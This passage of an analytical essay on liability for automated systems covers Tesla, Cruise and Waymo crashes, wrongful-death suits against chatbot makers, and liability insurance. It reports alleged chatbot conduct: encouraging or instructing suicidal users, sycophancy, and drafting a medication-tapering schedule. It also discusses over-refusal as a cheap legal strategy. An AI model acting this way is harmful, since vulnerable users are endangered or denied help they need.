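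The order covered marketing in one state, so it does not explain why Tesla stopped offering Autopilot in two countries. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026) reports that, at about the same time, Tesla stopped selling FSD for a one-time payment of $8,000 and began charging $99 a month. Dropping Autopilot pushed owners towards that subscription.

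The verdict may have made Tesla more willing to give up the name, since the plaintiffs had attacked the same marketing. Buyers are also pursuing a class action over Tesla's "self-driving" promises. But the DMV's case began long before the verdict, and its main hearing ended a week before the jury ruled.

The change to driver monitoring is harder to reconcile with deterrence. Four months after a jury punished Tesla over a driver distracted by his phone, Elon Musk said the latest FSD would allow texting "depending on context of surrounding traffic" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state. Musk's pay package includes a target of 10 million active FSD subscriptions, and he has called texting what people "really" want to do in the car. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain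 Situations* (2025) notes that Tesla did not accept liability for drivers who texted.

If the verdict had made Tesla more cautious about anything, it should have been drivers using their phones. That is true even though Tesla hasn't yet exhausted its appeals and could argue that the new FSD is so much better than the Autopilot of 2019 that a glance at a phone is less dangerous. The punitive award was only about 0.02% of Tesla's value at the time, which was roughly $1tn. Electrek puts the company's exposure to lawsuits at up to $14.5bn, so a series of such verdicts might have more effect.

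Tesla's changes to its cameras are better evidence that liability may have helped. Story's death led to both a lawsuit and a federal investigation into whether FSD fails in sun glare, dust and fog. The regulator escalated that investigation in March 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), Tesla's executives told investors in April that they had changed cameras on older cars to address the problem, and the lawsuit settled soon afterwards. The investigation probably put more pressure on Tesla than the lawsuit did, because it could end in a recall of millions of cars.

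### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, got into trouble after one of its cars injured a woman in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked her into the car's path. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

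Cruise showed officials a video the next day, but its staff did not mention the dragging, and the California DMV said it had not seen that part. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, and that a bad internet connection may have interrupted the video. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

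The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. Within a month, it recalled the software in 950 cars so they would stay still after a similar collision, and its chief executive resigned.

The financial penalties came later. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5m to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false report, under an agreement that let it avoid trial. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8m to $12m. These payments came to less than $15m, while General Motors had spent more than $10bn on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the taxis would still need.

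Cruise changed its software and lost its permits and much of the public's trust before it paid the woman anything, and no court ever awarded her damages. The DMV could act quickly because driverless taxis need its permission to operate. Tesla doesn't need such a permit to sell driver assistance, which may be one reason its changes came more slowly. General Motors might have given up on Cruise anyway, since Cruise was losing billions of dollars.

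### How safe are Waymo's taxis?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has published more safety data than its rivals. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at about 90%.

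The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive. They include drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The 2025 paper covered city streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so it provides little evidence about motorways or snow. Waymo's staff wrote it, though other researchers reviewed it for the journal.

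These data are much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. At that rate, human drivers would have had fewer than two deaths in 127 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

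People have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, but it can be hard to blame the software. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a man in another car. Waymo has also faced lawsuits over injuries. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued after a passenger opened a Waymo's door into her path. She alleged that the car's system for warning passengers about cyclists had failed.

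Waymo has also changed its software after crashes that hurt nobody. It issued a recall in early 2024 after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Its repairs do not always work. In November 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA was examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, and that most of the violations had happened after the company finished a software repair.

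Waymo's record may be due to liability, but the company also depends on permits and saw what happened to Cruise. The effects of these two pressures cannot be separated using the crash figures.

### A safer car with a bigger bill

Even if Waymo's figures are right, its cars will sometimes kill people who would have survived with a human driver. As with the triage tool, full liability can keep a safer product off the road, especially if the human drivers it competes with pay for only a small part of the harm they cause.

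Suppose a region's taxis cover 800 million miles a year. Human drivers kill ten people over that distance, and a driverless fleet would kill two. The human-driven taxis cost $1,600m a year to run and the driverless ones would cost $1,590m. Human drivers and their insurers pay an average of $1m per death, but under strict liability the driverless company would pay the full $13m.

| Rule | Human-driven fleet's yearly cost | Driverless fleet's yearly cost | Does the driverless fleet launch? |
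|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the driverless company only | $1,610m | $1,616m | No |
| Negligence, if the driverless company is careful | $1,610m | $1,590m | Yes |
| Both fleets pay $13m for every death | $1,730m | $1,616m | Yes |

Under the first rule, the driverless-car company waits until its running costs fall by more than another $6m. Eight more people die for each year it waits. American product liability law is not quite this strict, but under it a car can be safer than human drivers and still be defective.

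A negligence rule removes the delay, but it also weakens a careful company's reason to prevent the two remaining deaths. If an $8m sensor would prevent one of them, a company that pays $13m per death would buy it. Under negligence, the company needs to buy it only if a court is likely to decide that a reasonable company would have.

The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that courts switch from strict liability to negligence once a machine is safer than a person, to avoid discouraging automation. Much would then depend on the standard to which courts held the car. If they compared it with an average driver, its maker could stop improving it once it passed that low standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a higher standard, the "careful and competent" human driver. A comparison with the best rival system would put even more pressure on companies to improve.

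Charging human drivers the same amount per death gives the best result in the example. The driverless fleet launches, and its owner still buys the $8m sensor. The charge on human drivers could be lower than $13m, because anything above $1.6m per death makes the driverless fleet cheaper. But few drivers could pay such sums themselves, so they would need far more insurance. Few politicians would propose charging drivers $13m for each death, because at 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, it would cost someone who drives 12,000 miles a year about $2,000 annually, before counting injuries.

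The delay in the example also depends on the two fleets costing almost the same to run. The driverless company's $26m bill is about three cents a mile, while a human-driven taxi costs $2 a mile. If driverless taxis were even 5% cheaper to run, they would launch under all three rules. If each death led to an award as large as the $243m in *Benavides*, the bill would be about 61 cents a mile, enough to keep a much safer car off the road. But most of that verdict was punishment for gross negligence or worse, and a company that had been careful and honest should not have to pay that part.

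Liability can also favour a less safe kind of system. Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in *Benavides* because the driver, McGee, was responsible for the rest, and Hanson Bridgett points out that a driverless truck would have no driver to take that share. If a supervised system killed six people over the same 800 million miles and its maker paid a third of $13m for each, its maker would owe $26m, the same amount the driverless company owes for killing two.

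## What have chatbot companies changed after users died?

Chatbot companies have changed their products faster than Tesla changed Autopilot, although no jury appears to have ordered any of them to pay for a user's death. Most public information about these deaths comes from the families' lawsuits, and the courts have not yet decided whether the families' accounts are right.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

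Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old in the *Garcia* case, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024. His mother alleges that his conversations with the chatbot were sexually explicit and harmed his mental health. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes screenshots from her complaint in which he tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and it appears to normalise or even encourage them.

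In October 2024, Garcia sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. After a judge let her product claims proceed in May 2025, other plaintiffs filed three more suits that September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

On 7 January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a group of suits, including those over the suicides of two teenagers (Law360, *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The terms are confidential, and the companies did not admit liability (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). A jury had been due to hear Garcia's case in November 2026.

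### The families suing OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents allege that GPT-4o, the model he used in ChatGPT, made him dependent on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and eventually gave him instructions for suicide, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his messages were but let the conversations continue because the company put engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). In an amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI loosened its rules before releasing GPT-4o, telling the model to keep talking to suicidal users when it had previously told models to refuse. If that is true, the family can blame a decision made by people at OpenAI as well as the model itself.

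Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48 in these seven suits and the Raines' suit. One of them, Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and it allegedly replied with an approving farewell (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*).

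Families brought many more cases in 2026. In March, Joel Gavalas filed the first wrongful-death suit over Google's Gemini after his 36-year-old son died by suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June over her daughter's suicide.

One of the October cases concerned the death of Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from Lebanon. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. His family alleges that the chatbot later acted as his philosophy mentor and drew him into dark conversations about existence. In March 2026, the month before he died, he asked it whether he should kill himself, and it allegedly did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

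On 27 October the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her seizure medicine, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The schedule reduced her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that no court has tested the claim that the schedule contributed to her death.

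By December 2026, 33 suits against OpenAI, not all of them over deaths, were at an early stage before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and there appears to be no trial date. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported combining the cases and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over. The Raines probably had the most to lose from waiting, because they had sued months before most of the others.

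The largest group among the other suits concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Edelson PC filed seven suits in April, and The Guardian reported 30 more in September. If no cases were counted twice, these and the San Francisco cases total 70, far more than the dozen Axios counted.

### Nine states sue

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It claims that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued the company. They filed eight separate suits but use the same outside lawyers, and many passages in the suits are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling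 Up at OpenAI*). All of them except Arizona's are Republicans. The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite ChatGPT's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and say OpenAI never fulfilled a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Their case is easier to prove than a family's because, under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by showing that a company misled people, without proving that the product caused anyone's death.

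The states could also win court orders changing how ChatGPT works, which families suing for damages usually can't. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking these orders as well as civil penalties and damages. Some of their demands would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, so a court could end up ordering the alignment work that others have only asked companies to do.

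OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry. It had reason to take the suits seriously, because Meta had recently agreed to an $18bn settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That settlement is more than 70 times the *Benavides* verdict against Tesla.

### What changed, and when

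| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line, and tighter filters for minors | Garcia sues the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for under-18s | Two Texas families sue, and the state opens an investigation |
| August 2025 | OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises improvements | The Raines sue the same day |
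| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, including alerts about possible self-harm | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to distress | California passes a law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before it announced the ban in October |
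| January 2026 | OpenAI starts using software to predict which users are under 18 | California's law takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A court combines 12 suits against the company |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Meta reaches its settlement with the states |

The same-day announcements suggest that lawsuits at least affect when companies announce safeguards. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI posted its planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued. But parental controls take more than a day to build, so some of the work may have begun before the suit. Adam had died four months earlier, newspapers had been reporting on users' delusions for months, and OpenAI had added break reminders three weeks before the suit.

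When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. It did not give the lawsuits as a reason, but a defendant has good reason not to, because that could sound like an admission. The ban went further than California's new law required, and no court had ordered it. The company lost some of its users as a result, which makes the ban the clearest case in the table of a company giving up part of its business.

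In August 2025, Meta began training its chatbots not to discuss suicide and self-harm with teenagers. The immediate pressure came from a Reuters investigation and a Senate inquiry, so press coverage and the threat of regulation can produce similar changes without a wave of lawsuits over deaths.

OpenAI's reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o are also unclear. The company first removed the model in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, but restored it for paying customers within days because they complained. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again the following February, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. By then GPT-4o was central to the lawsuits, which may have made OpenAI less willing to give in to complaints a second time.

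In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman said OpenAI would relax many of the restrictions it had placed on ChatGPT because of mental health concerns. He argued that the company had dealt with the serious problems and that the restrictions made ChatGPT less enjoyable for users without mental health problems.

The suits probably influenced the companies, since many of the changes address the families' complaints about minors, long conversations, replies to people in crisis and GPT-4o itself. But reporters and senators made the same complaints, often using transcripts from the families' lawsuits. The publicity was therefore partly a result of the litigation, as Goldberg and Zipursky would expect, and should be counted with damages as an effect of liability. Reporters might still have found some of this material without the suits.

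### Do the changes work?

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the test and decided what counted as acceptable. It deliberately made the conversations harder than usual, so the 9% failure rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users.

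Outside researchers have found more mixed results. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND published a study on the day the Raines sued, before most of OpenAI's changes. They asked clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions the clinicians considered most dangerous. But the chatbots hardly distinguished between the levels of risk below that, and ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions the clinicians rated high-risk.

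That October, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o with 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43% of the older model's. OpenAI objected that the group had used its developer interface, which lacks some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. That is a good reason not to treat the figures as a measure of what teenagers see, but it also suggests that many of the improvements are in the app rather than in the model.

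Single questions are an easier test than the conversations in the lawsuits, which sometimes lasted for months. In November 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry lab tested four leading chatbots as teenagers might use them. The chatbots did fairly well when a user plainly mentioned suicide, but much worse when the warning signs emerged over a long exchange. OpenAI had admitted this weakness in August.

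In 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. A crisis-line banner appeared every time they described a patient with suicidal thoughts, but it never appeared in 16 attempts when they added normal laboratory results to the same description. A developer that had tested only the first description would have missed this failure.

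Teenagers can avoid parental controls and age checks. Soon after OpenAI launched its parental controls, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got round them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Age prediction should help prevent this, if it recognises that the new account belongs to a teenager. Fowler also found that an alert about self-harm took about a day to reach him as the parent.

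Character.AI's ban has the advantage of not depending on the chatbot to respond appropriately. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers with urgent health problems, including suicidal thoughts. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately 83% of the time, but companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, did so only 22% of the time. Keeping teenagers off companion chatbots may therefore do more good than another warning, if they do not lie about their age or move to a worse app.

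Mathias Habib died after OpenAI introduced parental controls and age prediction and withdrew GPT-4o. If his family's account is right, those changes did not protect him. But one death can't show how often they work, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI's software had identified him as a child.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

People who are already thinking about suicide are more likely to raise the subject with a chatbot, so a death after such a conversation does not show that the conversation caused it. The plaintiffs' lawyers in San Francisco put ChatGPT's weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025. If those users died by suicide at roughly the national rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 9,500 such deaths annually even if ChatGPT had no effect. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, showed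 explicit signs of planning or intending suicide.

A lawsuit is about one person, though, and the transcript may show much more than these averages can. A reply that supplied instructions or argued against telling a parent is better evidence than the fact that a conversation took place. Courts have also accepted that words can cause a suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to go through with killing himself.

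Carter knew what she was doing, but families suing a chatbot company can't rely on that kind of intent. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which means that someone who was merely careless did not legally cause it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it owes its users no greater duty than the pastors owed him. The families' best answer is that ChatGPT made things worse, rather than simply failing to help.

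Bowen Wan's parents may find their case easier to prove, because stopping epilepsy medicine suddenly or incorrectly is known to cause dangerous seizures. A neurologist could compare the alleged schedule with normal practice. Her parents would still have to show that she relied on the schedule and would not have stopped the medicine anyway.

OpenAI's response to the Raines' lawsuit shows how companies are likely to defend themselves. The company cited Adam's earlier mental illness and said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times, according to the think tank AEI. The referrals help OpenAI because they suggest that its safeguards worked and Adam ignored them, but they also help his parents because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and could have responded more effectively.

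OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from seeking help to harm themselves or bypassing the safeguards. This seems its weakest argument, because any company with millions of young users knows that teenagers ignore such terms, and product law generally expects makers to design for foreseeable misuse.

Prior illness is a better defence, but it isn't conclusive either. Under an old rule of tort law, a defendant can't escape liability merely because the victim was unusually vulnerable. OpenAI would have to persuade a jury that Adam would have died anyway. The Habib family's lawyers seem to have anticipated this defence. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

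### Cheaper ways to avoid a lawsuit

A company could reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot refuse to discuss distress. In McBain's study, Gemini often declined even low-risk questions, such as requests for basic statistics on suicide, and he suggested that Google might have "gone overboard". A policy of refusal would also put at risk any benefit people get from talking to a chatbot. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide, though the study relied on the students' own accounts and had no comparison group.

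Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot's conversations about suicide prevent 30 deaths a year and cause ten. If the company pays for the ten deaths it causes but earns nothing for the 30 it prevents, it saves money by refusing every such conversation, and 20 more people die each year. Improving the model until it caused only two deaths would be far better, but refusing would still be cheaper for the company. Courts could make refusal less attractive by holding a company responsible when its chatbot abandons someone in obvious danger, though that would greatly extend the law in *Nally*.

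A company might also choose to know less about its users. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the killer's account eight months before the shooting, and that managers overruled staff who wanted to tell the police. OpenAI has admitted not alerting them, and Altman has apologised. A rival could conclude that it is legally safer not to monitor conversations, or to delete them quickly. It could reasonably justify deleting chats, since users tell chatbots things they would not want a court to read. But deletion would destroy the evidence that families need and that engineers could use to find dangerous replies. Courts can punish a company for deleting records once it expects a lawsuit, but have much less power over a deletion policy it adopted years earlier.

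Other companies can learn little from Character.AI's confidential settlements, as with Tesla's, and no jury in Sewell Setzer's case will now decide whether the chatbot was defective. Garcia was entitled to accept an offer rather than relive her son's death at a trial. The attorneys general, by contrast, sue on behalf of the public and usually publish the terms when they settle. If OpenAI promises them changes to ChatGPT, its competitors will probably be able to read the terms.

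## What does liability insurance do to the incentive to be careful?

When a family wins damages or settles, an insurer often pays most of the money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers pay about 90% of what tort victims receive. The largest AI companies probably pay a larger share of their own losses, but most hospitals and small developers rely on insurance. Whether liability for a death still gives them a reason to be more careful depends on what their policies cover and how insurers set premiums.

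### How a policy works

A company pays a premium, usually once a year, for a liability policy. In return, the insurer agrees to pay certain claims that other people bring against the company, up to a maximum called the limit. The company pays the first part of each claim, called the deductible.

Suppose the triage developer has a policy with a $10m limit and a $500,000 deductible, and a jury awards the woman's family $12m. The developer pays the first $500,000, the insurer pays the next $10m, and the developer pays the remaining $1.5m.

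Many policies also give the insurer a duty to defend, which means it must hire and pay lawyers if the allegations might fall within the policy. In some policies the legal fees come out of the limit. With a $10m limit and a $12m award, a defence costing $2m would leave $8m for the award and raise the developer's own share from $2m to $4m. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, notes that such terms often push insurers towards early settlement.

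Liability policies generally exclude harm the company intended, and California doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages. If a California court awarded punitive damages against a developer for hiding its test results, the developer would have to pay them itself.

Insurers may also not have to defend a company against a lawsuit. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction, as Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS. The plaintiffs had accused Meta of negligent design. General liability policies usually cover accidents, and insurers can argue that a design choice isn't an accident. The families suing OpenAI also blame deliberate choices, so the allegations most likely to anger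 a jury may give OpenAI's insurers a reason not to pay.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard can affect companies as well as workers, because an insured company's mistakes are paid for by its insurer. Under strict liability, the triage developer expected to pay $50m a year for 20 deaths, or $12.5m if it prevented 15 of them. Suppose it can now prevent those 15 for $30m instead of $60m, by paying doctors already on duty to recheck doubtful rankings. Without insurance it would do so, because spending $30m would save it $37.5m in liability.

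Suppose an insurer agrees to pay every claim in full for a flat premium of $50m. The developer would still have to pay for the doctors, but the insurer would keep the $37.5m saving. If the insurer instead charges $50m without the rechecks and $12.5m with them, the developer gets the saving back.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly cost without the rechecks | Yearly cost with them | Does it pay for the rechecks? |
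|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50m | $42.5m | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $50m | $80m | No |
| Full cover, premium tied to safety | $50m | $42.5m | Yes |

These figures leave out the insurer's costs and profit. A developer might be willing to pay those too, because a premium is easier to plan for than a year in which a dozen families win lawsuits against it.

A deductible restores only part of the incentive. Ten of the 20 deaths lead to payment, and the rechecks would reduce that to an average of two and a half. With a deductible of $1m per claim, the developer would save $7.5m by preventing the other claims, far less than the $30m the rechecks cost. The deductible would have to be at least $4m to match that cost, and the policy would then cover at most $1m of an average $5m award.

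The insurer could also wait for claims to fall before cutting the premium, but lawsuits take years. If the discount came after three years, the developer would already have spent $90m on rechecks. It would then gain $7.5m a year and need another 12 years to break even, and it would have replaced the tool many times by then.

If the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it may charge both the same. Suppose a rival of the same size already pays for rechecks and expects $12.5m in claims. If the insurer charged both companies the average of their expected claims, $31.25m, the careful one would pay $18.75m more than its own expected claims and the careless one $18.75m less. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that insurers could easily misprice AI developers' coverage this way, because they can't see how well each one tests its models. The careful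 company might then drop its insurance, leaving the insurer with the more dangerous customer.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that inspects the tool could test it on old cases with known diagnoses and offer the discount immediately, without waiting for lawsuits. It could make rechecks a condition of the policy, or refuse to insure a developer that had skipped testing. It could also pay for research into why such tools miss torn aortas. In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers that use these methods do much of a government regulator's work, and sometimes do it better.

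Insurers have a financial reason to make their customers safer. Once an insurer has agreed a premium, every claim it prevents saves it money. Preventing claims also lets it charge less than its competitors.

The Institute for Law & AI describes several cases in which insurers improved safety. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build with brick. Property insurers later paid for safety standards for electrical equipment, and after the Second World War car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century, although better roads, medical care and federal rules also contributed.

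In 2022, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz questioned this view. An insurer that pays for safety research can't keep all the benefit, because a rival can offer its customers a lower premium once they are safer. Insurers can also make money from a dangerous industry if they charge enough. Abraham and Schwarcz point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to complete checklists that did little for safety.

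There is good evidence that tying premiums to safety can make policyholders more careful. Michigan stopped paying to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks and left their owners to buy private insurance. The private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, which the state fund had not done. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in a 2011 paper that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Trout also cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in the hope of a discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them about 30% safer still.

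But a fuel tank is much easier for an insurer to inspect than a company's decisions. Trout cites research finding that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. Another study found that insurers covering discrimination claims mainly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits. An AI developer's insurer could likewise spend its money on improving disclaimers instead of the model.

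### What cyber insurers did

Insurance against hacking and data breaches is the closest test case for AI insurance because in both cases the technology changes quickly and customers know more about their own systems than insurers do. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s. Insurers gradually excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber policies, which became a large business in the 2010s.

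Insurers made money from cyber policies. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3bn in insured losses, but Trout reports that American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32% of their premiums. Insurers have also set some useful requirements for customers, such as using a second means of identification when logging in.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff nevertheless concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. According to Allen's summary, their reasons were that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

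The way companies respond to breaches is even more discouraging, because it often limits what they learn about preventing the next one. Insurers often send a lawyer to take charge, and the lawyer hires the engineers who investigate. This arrangement protects the company if someone sues, because American law can keep communications with lawyers out of court. In a 2022 study based on more than 60 interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often told investigators not to write reports or recommend improvements, because a plaintiff might obtain them.

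The hospital's insurer could respond to the woman's death in the same way. A lawyer might advise the hospital not to record why the tool ranked her nineteenth. The developer might then never hear about it, in which case the tool would rank the next patient with a torn aorta just as low.

### When does insurance make companies safer?

Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though other organisations funded the research. In his account, insurance can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care, for example because they are overconfident, are racing their rivals or could not pay for a disaster. The insurer's efforts must also outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates.

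He expects insurers to do the most good where a single accident could cause at least $100m of harm to strangers. He expects less where the victims are the company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Industry insiders also told him that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100m. He thinks insurers work best if they specialise in one industry, especially if their policyholders own them, because the policyholders then share the savings from safety research.

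Trout thinks strict liability also helps because it leaves less room for legal manoeuvring. Under negligence, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer covering the whole industry would then want every developer to meet the usual standard, but it could lose money if that standard rose. It might pay a developer that had fallen behind to improve its testing, but oppose a new test that no developer had yet adopted.

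Trout sees great potential for insurance to make the leading AI developers more careful, but doesn't expect insurers to achieve much without government help. Insurers are reluctant to cover catastrophes from a new technology with almost no record of claims. He would require a few developers to buy at least about $2bn of cover for named catastrophes, and expects this to create an insurer devoted to the problem.

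His analysis is much less encouraging about individual deaths. A teenager who talks to a chatbot is a customer, and one death falls far below the scale at which he thinks insurers are most useful. But he finds that liability and insurance can do more when customers can't judge a product's safety, as is the case for a teenager using a chatbot. The woman in the waiting room isn't the developer's customer, but her death is still a small claim for an insurer.

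Trout also argues that insurers can help without knowing how safe a particular model is, by basing premiums on simple facts such as a company's size and the industries it serves. If 200 hospitals use the triage tool, an insurer could charge its developer $250,000 for each one. The developer would then stop selling to hospitals where the tool brought in less than that. It would have no extra reason to pay for the rechecks, so in Shavell's terms the premium would affect its activity but not its care.

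### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains what each exclusion removes from general liability policies.

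| ISO form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes | Does it exclude deaths? |
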